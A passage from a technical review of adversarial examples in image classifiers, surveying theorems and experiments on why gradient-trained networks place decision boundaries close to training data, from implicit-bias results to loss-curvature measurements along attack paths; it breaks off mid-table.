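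make the squared length of all the weights as small as possible, while giving every training point a logit gap of at least 1

The result holds for gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on networks whose output scales as a power of their weights. The limit is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be optimal. A smaller weight norm means a wider margin in input space for a linear classifier, but not necessarily for a ReLU network.

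Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with d training points. Point i has the value √d in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere, and each class has half the points. One hidden unit per point is enough to classify them all, and there are at least two ways to do it:

| | With biases | Without biases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of unit j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
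| Bias of unit j | −1 | 0 |
| Logit gap at every training point | 1 | 1 |
| Change that can flip a label, d = 3,072 | at least 27.7 | 2.8 |

With biases, each unit stays off until the input is fairly close to its own point, so a small change to one training point affects only one unit. Without biases, every point is exactly at the threshold of all the other units. An attacker can then add a small multiple of every point from the other class to the input. This slightly activates 1,536 opposing units, whose contributions add up.

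The fragile network still does better on the objective. Even if each unit's weights are divided between the two layers to minimise their total square, the robust network's total squared weight is 55 times as large, almost entirely because of the biases.

This example compares only two networks, but Vardi and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose m training points have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each class has a fixed share of them. There is a robust network for which changing the prediction on any training point requires moving that point a distance of order √d. But for the network at any KKT point, adding a single vector of length about √(d/m) to the training points of one class and subtracting it from those of the other flips every prediction. This vector is a multiple of the sum of the training points, with one class's points negated. It depends only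 on the data, so the same vector works on every two-layer network that training could converge to, whatever the network's width or starting weights.

The number of points can be at most (d + 1)/(3(q + 1)), where q is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. With d = 3,072, that allows 1,024 exactly perpendicular points but only about eight random ones. Experiments suggest the result holds more widely. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points in up to 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the points had logit gaps within 10% of the smallest, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all of those points. To get close to the limit of long training, however, they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond normal practice.

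*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) replaces single points with k clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. The training set can then be much larger than the number of dimensions, d, and the result covers new inputs as well as training points. The paper proves that the limiting networks classify new inputs accurately at any width, even with far more weights than training examples. A change of order √(d/k) to an input still flips their predictions, although a robust network again exists.

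If the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier also classifies new inputs correctly, but fooling it takes a change of order √d. Both classifiers fit the same data, with the same empty space between clusters, so that space alone doesn't explain why the network's boundary is close to the data. The boundary is close because the network is biased towards weights with small norm. The attack on the network also stays within the span of the cluster centres, so it doesn't need directions in which the data don't vary.

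The assumptions are restrictive at realistic sizes. With d = 3,072, exactly perpendicular centres and clusters with a radius of about 1, they allow at most nine clusters. With nine clusters, √(d/k) is 18, ignoring constants, while half the distance between two centres is 39. The gap becomes very large only with many more clusters, which requires many more dimensions.

In other settings, the same tendency toward short weights leads to a robust boundary. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied two ReLU units with biases and one training point of each class, at −1 and +1. Gradient descent moves the boundary toward 0, the best possible place, but the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/ln t in training time t, as in the linear case. If the starting weights make the leading constant 1, the boundary is still about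 0.14 away after 1,000 units of training time and 0.07 away after a million. They used exponential loss, but logistic loss has the same tail.

Smorodinsky and colleagues conjecture that larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster. Slow convergence would not always be harmful, since in the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, the network that training converges to is itself fragile.

### A different activation or finer labels

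*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) keeps the clustered data but changes the activation. Its units raise the ReLU output to a power p and divide by the length of the weight vector to the power p − 1. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by cos^(p−1) θ, where θ is the angle between the input and the weights. With p = 3, a unit whose weights are at 60° to the input outputs a quarter of what an ordinary ReLU unit would.

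Small contributions then add up to less. Suppose there are ten perpendicular cluster centres of length 1, five in each class, and the input starts at one centre, where the supporting output is 1. Adding 0.2 times each opposing centre moves the input a distance of about 0.45. With ordinary ReLU units, this raises the opposing output to 5 × 0.2 = 1, which equals the supporting output. With p = 3, the opposing output rises only to 5 × 0.2³ = 0.04.

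Min and Vidal compared two classifiers for data with K clusters. The first has ReLU units that point along the average of each class's cluster centres, and it fails at a perturbation of about 1/√K. The second has a modified unit for each centre, and when its parameter p is at least 2, it withstands perturbations up to about √2/2 for any number of clusters. With ten clusters, these limits are about 0.32 and 0.71.

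The new activation also affects which of these solutions training tends to reach. When the weights start very small, they first align with certain directions and only later grow. All the centres of its class that activate a ReLU unit pull it equally, so it ends up near their average. With p = 3, nearby centres pull it more strongly, and it tends to end up at one of them.

Min and Vidal proved that these explicit classifiers are robust, but only conjectured that training reaches them. They supported the conjecture with a partial analysis of early training and experiments on synthetic data. On real data, they trained networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Higher powers made the networks more robust and slightly more accurate, even though the hidden units did not learn individual digits, as the theory would suggest they should. The activation therefore seems to help for reasons the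 proof does not cover.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the ReLU half of the conjecture for clusters whose centres are perpendicular and equally long. Their proof covers a finite number of gradient descent steps, not just the limit, but it assumes small starting weights and a fixed output layer. Each hidden unit learns a nearly equal average of its class's centres, which makes the network vulnerable to input changes of order √(d/k).

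They also proved that labelling each cluster separately leads a two-layer ReLU network to learn the cluster centres individually. Combining the cluster predictions into two classes then gives a classifier that withstands input changes of order √d, which is the best possible. The inputs and the empty space between them are the same as in training with only two labels, but two-label training doesn't reward the network for telling apart clusters of the same class.

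The early averaging depends little on the shape of cross-entropy. When all outputs are close to zero, any loss that depends only on the logit gap has nearly the same slope for every example, so all the examples have about equal weight in the gradient. The shape matters more for the results of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues, which rely on the loss having an exponential tail, but focal loss and several other alternatives have such a tail too.

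### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved a different kind of result in 2019, in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each. Follow a ray outwards from the origin, through the inputs αx for ever larger α. Past some point, the ray stays in one region, where each logit has the form

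zⱼ(αx) = α · (vⱼ·x) + aⱼ

with vⱼ and aⱼ fixed. The gap between two logits then grows in proportion to α, unless their slopes happen to be equal. If no region gives two classes the same vector vⱼ, ties occur only on a negligible set of rays. Along almost every ray, the confidence therefore tends to 1, however far the input is from anything in the training set.

The theorem holds for any weights that meet this condition, so neither more data nor a different loss can prevent high confidence far from the data as long as softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The theorem also implies nothing about the margin. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the vertical boundary has the widest possible margin and a logit gap of 3x₁. At the input (10, 1000), far from the training points, the gap is 30 and the confidence is almost 100%. Because pixel values are bounded, most of each ray lies outside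 the set of possible images.

The proposed remedy was to add noise images to training and penalise the network for being confident about them. A stronger version searches near each noise image for the point where the network is most confident and penalises confidence there. Such training can reduce confidence on implausible inputs within the range of real pixel values, but the theorem still applies to the network beyond that range.

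Later methods changed how the network computes its probabilities. In 2020, Meinke and Hein combined a classifier with explicit models of the data density. They proved that the combined prediction approaches equal probabilities for all classes where the density of the training data is negligible. The same year, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig treated the last layer's weights as uncertain. Far from the data, the uncertainty in a logit grows as fast as the logit, so the confidence levels off below 1.

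Both approaches address overconfidence without moving the boundary. Mixing a prediction with equal probabilities does not change how the classes rank. With two classes, symmetric uncertainty around a logit gap also does not change which class is more likely.

### From two layers to practical networks

The four theorems about fragile trained networks need different things from the data and from training:

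| | Data | Layers trained | Training time | Fragile direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melamed and colleagues | Exactly in a flat subspace | First | Any | Perpendicular to the data |
| Vardi and colleagues | Nearly perpendicular points | Both | Infinite | Signed sum of the points |
| Frei and colleagues | Nearly perpendicular clusters | Both | Infinite | Signed sum of the centres |
| Li and colleagues | Perpendicular clusters | First | Finite | Signed sum of the centres |

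Weights outside the subspace stay frozen even if the output layer is trained or the network has more than two layers. In any fully connected network, the gradient for a first-layer weight vector is a multiple of the input, which lies in the subspace, so the perpendicular part of the weight vector keeps its initial value. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the first layer's weighted sums. Since training never uses the frozen weights, the perpendicular part of the input gradient has length about |g| · √(ℓ/d). In the model of Melamed and colleagues, |g| is √(k/m), which is below 1. Training the later layers can make |g| much larger, which could supply the missing amplification.

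The assumption that the data lie exactly in a subspace is harder to defend. CIFAR-10 varies a little in the remaining directions, so the weights there change slowly instead of staying fixed. If the variation in one of these directions is a sixteenth of that in a leading direction, learning takes roughly 256 times as many steps. Adam can also move weights out of the subspace, because it rescales the step for each weight separately.

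The argument is weaker still for convolutional networks. Their first layer applies the same small filters across the whole image, and a filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights. The filter's gradient is a combination of image patches. These almost certainly vary in all 27 dimensions, even if whole images occupy a small part of image space, so no first-layer weight is frozen. Many image classifiers also use L2 regularisation, which would gradually remove frozen weights, yet these classifiers are still fragile.

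The proof fails on a curved manifold because a direction that is perpendicular to the data at one image may lie along the data at another. Training on the second image then changes weights that training on the first would not. Melamed and colleagues left this case as an open problem. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) covers curved manifolds. It assigns each point the smallest change that takes it to the boundary and studies how much of the data lies within a given distance. But the theory takes the classifier as given and doesn't address whether training would put the boundary close to the data.

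The main weakness of the results about short weights is that they assume infinite training. Vardi's survey describes a simple linear network where large starting weights still lead to a different kind of solution from the one in the limit if training stops at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰. The proof by Li and colleagues avoids this assumption, but only for small starting weights.

Depth is less of an obstacle to the general theory. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the KKT convergence result to a broad class of deep networks, including ones with residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it. The result requires training to start from a sufficiently small loss. The premise that Vardi and Frei and their colleagues used therefore holds for these networks too, but their conclusion does not follow, since a KKT point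 of a deep network could be robust or fragile.

Other proofs cover deeper networks with random, untrained weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extend this work to convolutional networks. Results for random networks make it plausible that training starts from a fragile boundary, but Vardi and colleagues point out that a property of random networks may disappear during training.

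## Experiments that control the shape of the data

The proofs so far assume a shape for the data, but nobody knows the exact shape of a set of photographs. Experimenters can partly address this by building data with a known shape or changing real images in a known way, then measuring where training puts the boundary.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The points of one class are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and those of the other over a sphere of radius 1.3. The widest-margin boundary is a sphere of radius 1.15, at distance 0.15 from every data point.

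A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, trained with cross-entropy on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the input after each step to keep it on its original sphere, which preserves its true class. The attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The boundary looked almost ideal on random two-dimensional slices but was badly warped on slices that contained an attack direction.

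Adversarial examples therefore don't have to be off-manifold. These errors still fit the sparse-data explanation, because the sphere itself is almost empty. Even with about 25 million training points on the inner sphere, the training point nearest to a random new point is typically about 1.2 away. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) makes a similar objection, describing the spheres as under-sampled. When Gilmer and colleagues used fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors.

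The experiment also doesn't show that the shortest attack stays on the manifold. An attacker who moves straight outwards crosses even the ideal boundary after a distance of 0.15, which is less than 0.18.

A simpler model helps to explain how a boundary can be so warped and still almost never cause an error. Its logit gap is proportional to

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input and a positive value means the outer sphere. The model is right everywhere only if every coefficient α is between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all of them were. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 were outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰.

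The errors in the coefficients cancel out on random points. Suppose half the coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so all of them are wrong. A random point's length is spread almost evenly over the 500 directions, so only the average coefficient of 0.8 matters, and the model gets fewer than one random point in 10¹⁶ wrong. But an attacker can cause an error by moving a typical point on the inner sphere 0.26 along the sphere, which shifts its length towards the directions with a coefficient of 1.2. If the point can leave the sphere, the attacker only has to move it about 0.1, mostly outwards, to reach the boundary.

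Gilmer and colleagues also started this model with every coefficient in range and continued to train it with cross-entropy. The average test loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps and more and more coefficients left the range. Larger logit gaps on typical points can lower the average loss even if they create errors that a random sample never contains. The result is some of the most direct evidence against cross-entropy, since training with it damaged a boundary that was already correct. But they tested no other loss, and any loss that keeps favouring larger logit gaps could have the same effect.

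### A small error rate and a short distance

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for every classifier of the spheres, whatever its loss or architecture. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and a fraction μ of a normal distribution lies more than Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) standard deviations above its mean.

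Among all error sets of a given size, the one furthest from random points is a cap around one pole. Each coordinate of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere must therefore extend down to a height of 2.33/√n above the equator, which is 0.10 for n = 500. For an error rate of one in a million, the height is 0.21, so doubling the distance from a typical point to the nearest error requires an error rate about 10,000 times lower.

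In 60 networks of three designs, the measured distances were close to this limit. The first network fell a little short of it. That network made no errors on 10 million inner-sphere points, which implies an error rate below about 3 in 10 million. An error rate that low would allow an average distance of at least 0.22, but the network's average was 0.18.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that in trained image classifiers, the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class lies closer to a random image when the set has more dimensions.

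The limit for spheres doesn't carry over to real images. Gilmer and colleagues cut off the 1% of MNIST images that lie furthest out along a high-variance direction, and the average distance to the cut-off region was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The shape of the MNIST data would allow errors to be about five times as far away, so something other than that shape brings them close. A similar cut along a low-variance direction removed only 0.01% of the images, but the cut-off region was on average just 0.084 away. Boundary tilting relies on this geometry.

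### Higher-resolution images

General proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions assume that each class spreads widely over the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, using photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. They fitted a box around each class, aligned with its principal components. For the seeds, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the typical side of the box shrank from 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 × 96. The density of a class then grows so quickly with the dimension that the proofs no longer guarantee any adversarial examples. The box sizes are rough because they had to generate at least 30,000 altered copies per class from as few as 300 originals.

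Adversarial examples still became easier to make as the resolution rose. The same researchers prepared each dataset at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and attacked 192 networks, each trained at one resolution. They measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seeds, the required change fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ at the lowest resolution to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ at the highest.

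The Euclidean length of the change rose from 1.7 to 4.6 because the larger images have 39 times as many pixels. But enlarging an image by copying its pixels would multiply every distance by about 6, so the boundary came closer relative to the size of the images.

One of the models resizes every image to 224 × 224 before its network processes it, so the network's input dimension never changed. The distortion needed on the seeds still fell tenfold. Something other than input dimension must contribute, perhaps the finer detail in the larger images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the networks' architecture.

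### Random noise and directed search

The sphere network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a directed search found errors. High dimension explains much of this difference. In n dimensions, a random change of length δ moves an input about δ/√n along any given direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55, so random noise has to be about 55 times as long as the distance to a flat boundary to cross it one time in six.

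The bound that Sutton and colleagues proved makes this precise. For random changes of length up to δ, and a flat boundary at distance ε, the chance of crossing is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

If δ is five times ε, this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ for a CIFAR-10 image, so their 2,000 random changes per image should almost never have produced an error. But they did for a few percent of the images on which the attack succeeded. With changes up to ten times as long as the attack, the share rose to 41%, although the formula allows only about one image in 5,000. A likely reason is that the attack followed a single gradient direction and missed shorter routes, so it overestimated the margin. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

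The contrast was stronger on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where each image had 150,528 values. Random changes fooled a ResNet-50 on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images, even when they were up to ten times as long as the attack.

Sutton and colleagues also proved that the contrast can disappear if there is no gap between the classes. In their example, each class fills half of a ball and the two halves touch. In high dimensions, most points lie very close to the flat face, at a distance comparable to the δ/√n that noise moves them. Random noise therefore causes errors at a rate that doesn't shrink towards zero as the dimension grows, so random testing can reveal the vulnerability.

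Noise is a poor defence for the same reason. When Sutton and colleagues added large random changes to the training images, accuracy dropped sharply and the networks remained almost as easy to attack.

Sutton and colleagues trained these CIFAR-10 networks with squared error on probabilities instead of cross-entropy. Attacks still succeeded on most test images, so adversarial examples can arise without cross-entropy. The average Euclidean length of the perturbations was between 0.35 and 1.47, depending on the pair of classes. We can't tell from this result which loss leaves the wider margin, because there were no matching networks trained with cross-entropy.

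### Adding empty directions

In Gilmer and colleagues' experiment, the only direction that leaves the data manifold is the one that separates the classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell wanted to study the opposite case, in which the data is densely sampled and many directions leave the manifold. They called the number of directions perpendicular to the manifold its codimension.

Their first dataset has two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 random points on each. Their second has two parallel squares, 20 units wide and 2 units apart. The largest possible margin is 1 in both. They raised the codimension by adding coordinates that are zero for every point, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units using cross-entropy. On the circles, robustness fell steadily as the codimension rose, with both Adam and ordinary gradient descent.

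The weights on the added coordinates are frozen, like the weights Melamed and colleagues analysed. The experiment therefore agrees with their theorem in a case where the theorem's assumptions about the data hold exactly.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of single-step attacks on the circles. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* cites their work as showing that adversarial examples leave the manifold. The angles are weaker evidence than they look, as a comparison with random directions shows:

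| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular to the circle | Random directions within 10° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

A circle has only one direction along it at any point, so in 501 dimensions almost any change is nearly perpendicular to it. At codimension 1, the only perpendicular direction is the one that separates the classes, so even an attack on the ideal boundary would follow it. So the angles don't measure how much of an attack lies in the empty directions.

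Their sampling argument concerns adversarial training. A robust classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of the manifold, a region they call a tube. Adversarial training checks only the balls of radius ε around the training points. For N points on a flat two-dimensional surface of area V in d dimensions, the balls fill at most this share of the tube:

(2π/d) · ε²N/V

With 225 points on each square and ε = 1, the balls cover each square completely but fill at most 29% of the tube at codimension 10, 3.5% at codimension 100 and 0.7% at codimension 500.

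Adversarially trained networks did become easier to fool as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 1,682 and then 6,498 helped, mainly at low codimension. But a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns the label of the closest training point, resisted the attacks with only 450. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested it only on attacks built for the networks, which is a weak test, but they proved that nearest-neighbour classifiers are robust if the samples are dense enough. The required density depends on the manifold's dimension, not its codimension, because a point that moves perpendicular to its own square stays closer to the training points below it than to those on the other square. Unfilled volume is therefore harmless for a classifier that extends its labels sensibly into the empty space, so the networks' fragility must come from how they label that space.

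### Constant pixels in real images

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, added empty directions to CIFAR-10 by spreading each image over a larger grid and filling the new rows and columns with a constant. In their main experiment the grid was 160 × 160, so the original pixels made up 4% of it. A ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, reached 95.63% accuracy on the enlarged images, compared with 90.47% on the originals.

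AutoAttack, with pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, reduced the accuracy of the network for enlarged images to 0.00% and that of the ordinary network to 0.01%. When Bai and colleagues reset the inserted pixels in the attacked images to their constant value, accuracy recovered to 86.25%. They concluded that the network achieves its higher accuracy by forming steep boundaries along the added axes.

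The recovery shows that most of these attacks depended on the inserted pixels. It doesn't show that the network is robust to changes in the original pixels, because the attacks weren't designed to account for the reset, and an attacker who expected it could concentrate on those pixels. Accuracy after the reset was only 60.02% against a basic ten-step attack, lower than against the much stronger AutoAttack, so these figures don't rank attacks by strength. The experiment also can't show that gaining accuracy reduced robustness, since the ordinary network had almost no robustness to begin with.

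Their results for other grid spacings suggest where the steep directions come from. A convolutional filter moves across the image in steps of fixed size, and the same filter weight may meet an original pixel at one position and an inserted pixel at another. A change to the inserted pixel then acts through a weight that training has fitted to real image content. If the step size is a multiple of the grid spacing, this never happens. The inserted pixels then meet only weights that never see an original pixel. With a constant of 0, those weights are frozen except that L2 regularisation shrinks them. Sorting the 24 combinations of spacing and step size that Bai and colleagues tested by this rule gives a clear pattern:

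| Inserted pixels that meet weights fitted to real content | Number of combinations | Accuracy under AutoAttack after the reset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 13 | 70–91% |
| Some | 7 | 22–81% |
| None | 4 | 0% |

The reset has no effect in the last row because the attack has to work through the original pixels. Clean accuracy in those four cases was still 93% to 95%, so the gain in accuracy doesn't require steep boundaries along the added axes. Bai and colleagues attribute the effect of spacing to how evenly the filters sample the grid. But the table fits a simpler explanation, that an empty direction is fragile when the network handles it with weights fitted to something else.

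### Moving and removing features

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured the distance to the decision boundary separately in different sets of directions. Their first dataset had 100 dimensions, one of which separated the classes while the other 99 contained only noise. For a deep, fully connected network trained on this dataset, the median distance was 2.5 along the separating direction, 12.4 when the attack could use all 99 others, and 102 when it could use only three of those, chosen at random.

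So the network had learned to largely ignore directions that carry no information about the class. But the data does vary along these noise directions, and that variation can teach a network to ignore them. In these figures, a boundary also looks further away when an attack can use only a few directions at a time.

For real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided the directions by spatial frequency. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far away in high-frequency ones. When they swapped low and high frequencies in all the images and trained new networks, the distances largely swapped too. The pattern therefore comes from the data, not just the architecture. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across frequencies.

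They then removed the higher frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, which left 2,304 of the 3,072 directions exactly empty. A network trained on these images moved its boundary far away in the high-frequency directions, so boundaries don't stay close to the data in every empty direction. The network lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on unfiltered test images, so restoring the missing detail rarely changed its predictions. A network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 scored only 27% on the filtered images, so it did have boundaries in those directions.

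The same thing happened when a network already trained on ordinary images was then briefly trained on filtered ones. The network was convolutional, so its small filters also process the remaining low frequencies, and training could still change them. If the weights had been frozen, the old boundary would have stayed in place. The result is strong evidence against the claim that boundaries lie close to the data in every empty direction, at least for convolutional networks. It is less decisive about attacks that combine all 2,304 directions, because the measurements used a few at a time.

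A boundary can also move in response to very few training points. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions that kept their correct labels, and continued training. The boundary moved much further away from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack, but it moved far less around 1,000 unchanged images.

Another of their synthetic datasets produced a narrow margin even though the training data covered both directions that could separate the classes. Along one direction, the classes sat a small distance to either side of zero. Along the other, they alternated in positions 10 units apart, which allows a margin of 5 but requires a boundary with many separate pieces. The network used the alternating positions when the small distance was below 0.2. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the single straight boundary, which at that point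 left a margin of about 0.5 at most. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training favours boundaries that let straight paths connect points of the same class. The fragility here came from a preference for a simpler boundary, since the data covered both directions.

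## Measurements of the loss and the boundary around real images

In the controlled experiments, researchers chose the data and observed where training put the boundary. Other researchers have measured the loss and the boundary around individual images in networks trained on ordinary photographs.

### Curvature along an attack path

Walter and colleagues tracked the curvature of the loss during an attack. Their measure, relative sharpness, is the trace of the last layer's Hessian multiplied by the squared length of that layer's weights. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacked test images with ten steps of PGD, allowing pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. Relative sharpness rose quickly and peaked at the decision boundary. Beyond the boundary, it fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising, and the network assigned a wrong class a probability close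 to 1.

The formula for the Hessian predicts this pattern because its probability factor depends on how confident the network is, not on whether it is right. The experiment also showed that ten steps carry an image so far past the boundary that the curvature ends well below its starting value. The same rise and fall appeared in four earlier layers of one network, each measured separately, and in example attacks on three language models.

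Because attacked images end up in flatter regions than clean ones, a threshold on relative sharpness distinguished the two with 92% accuracy for one network. An attacker who knew the threshold could probably evade it by stopping the attack sooner, when the curvature matched that of a clean image.

Other losses also have flat regions. Walter and colleagues proved that the last layer's curvature also vanishes with growing confidence under squared error on probabilities, and under focal loss if γ is at least 1. Their proof excludes label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, but the result still holds because changing the targets only adds a term that is linear in the logits and so has no curvature. By contrast, squared error on the logit gap has a second derivative of 2 at every gap, so its curvature does not peak at the boundary.

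### Multiplying the last layer's weights

Walter and colleagues varied the curvature without moving the boundary by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. This multiplies every logit gap by the same factor, so no prediction changes. They then recalculated the loss along paths from a deliberately weak attack on the original network, which was still 90.33% accurate after the attack's 25 steps of length 0.001. The loss rose steadily from the first step when the factor was small, but with a factor of 50 it stayed almost constant for a long stretch and then jumped.

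A path along which the logit gap falls evenly from 5 to −5 has the same behaviour:

| Share of the path covered | Original logit gap | Loss, weights × 0.5 | Loss, weights × 1 | Loss, weights × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 25% | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 45% | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 55% | −0.5 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 5.0 |
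| 100% | −5 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 50 |

The boundary is halfway along the path in every column. A larger factor extends the flat stretch towards the boundary but never past it, because the loss at the boundary is always ln 2, or about 0.69.

Within a single network, images with lower relative sharpness tended to have longer flat stretches, though the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. One would expect this if images with larger logit gaps are usually further from the boundary. But the rescaled versions show that the relationship doesn't hold between networks.

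Multiplying the weights by 100 also caused clear gradient masking. Accuracy under a standard PGD attack rose from 0% to 93%, the same as on clean images, but the rescaled network still misclassified every adversarial example made for the original network.

A flat loss therefore doesn't show that a prediction is correct, because the loss is flat wherever the network is confident, on either side of the boundary. Flatness also doesn't reliably indicate the size of the margin. In an adversarially trained ResNet, the flat stretches were about 20 times as long as in the ordinary one, but the trace of the Hessian was slightly larger (1.0 compared with 0.6). Walter and colleagues attribute the larger trace mainly to the robust network's lower confidence.

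### Flatness among adversarially trained networks

An earlier paper, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), found that flatter networks were more robust, which seems to conflict with this. But it compared only adversarially trained networks, and it measured the flatness of the robust loss, which is the cross-entropy on attacked images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele changed each layer's weights at random by up to half their norm, attacked the test images again and recorded how much the robust loss rose.

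Across many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this rise and the robust loss itself was 0.85. The correlation dropped to 0.54 when they searched for the most damaging change to the weights instead of averaging over random changes. The table gives some of their results. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

| Change to standard adversarial training | Robust error | Average rise in robust loss |
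| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.8% | 1.21 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 0.32 |
| Training against changes to the weights as well | 54.3% | 0.35 |
| Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that seeks flat regions | 58.6% | 0.28 |
| Mish activation instead of ReLU | 59.8% | 1.56 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2% | 0.65 |

The flattest of these networks is not the most robust. The network with Mish units is sharper than the baseline but makes slightly fewer errors. Across all 19 methods that Stutz and colleagues list, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.7.

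Confidence probably explains part of the higher figure of 0.85. A network that makes errors with very high confidence has a high robust loss, and changing its weights can alter that loss a great deal. Stutz and colleagues found that when the robust loss is above 2.3, the loss from giving ten classes equal probabilities, lowering it has little effect on the error rate. Label smoothing, for example, nearly halved the average rise in robust loss but reduced robust error by only 1.6 percentage points.

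The two studies are compatible because Stutz and colleagues' measure includes an attack, so it contains information about errors near each image, while curvature at the clean image does not. Stutz and colleagues wrote that flatness of the clean loss can't be expected to correlate with robustness. They also designed their measure so that rescaling the weights would not distort it. Scaling one network's weights up or down changed the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting its robustness. Their measure stayed the same because it changes the weights in proportion to their size.

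Some evidence suggests that flatness helps cause robustness in these networks. Methods designed to find flat regions, such as Entropy-SGD, also reduced robust error. In the baseline network, flatness decreased during the same part of training in which robust loss on test images rose. But these methods may also change other things, and none of the results explains why an ordinary network's boundary is so close to the data.

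### Distances in fifty directions

Measuring the boundary itself is more direct, but two-dimensional slices can mislead. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reproduces slices in which the boundary near an image looks flat, strongly curved or far away, depending on the directions chosen.

Paiton and colleagues found 50 perpendicular directions around each image, one at a time. They searched for the shortest change that would make the network misclassify the image, then for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on. As with any attack, the distances they found are upper bounds on the true shortest distances.

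The table shows how slowly the distance grew on CIFAR-10. It gives the accuracy after a change of fixed length, according to the direction's position in the list. The MNIST column comes from a separate network trained on handwritten digits.

| Direction | CIFAR-10, ordinary, length 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ordinary, length 0.25 | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, length 1 | MNIST, ordinary, length 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
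| 1st | 51% | 2% | 36% | 2% |
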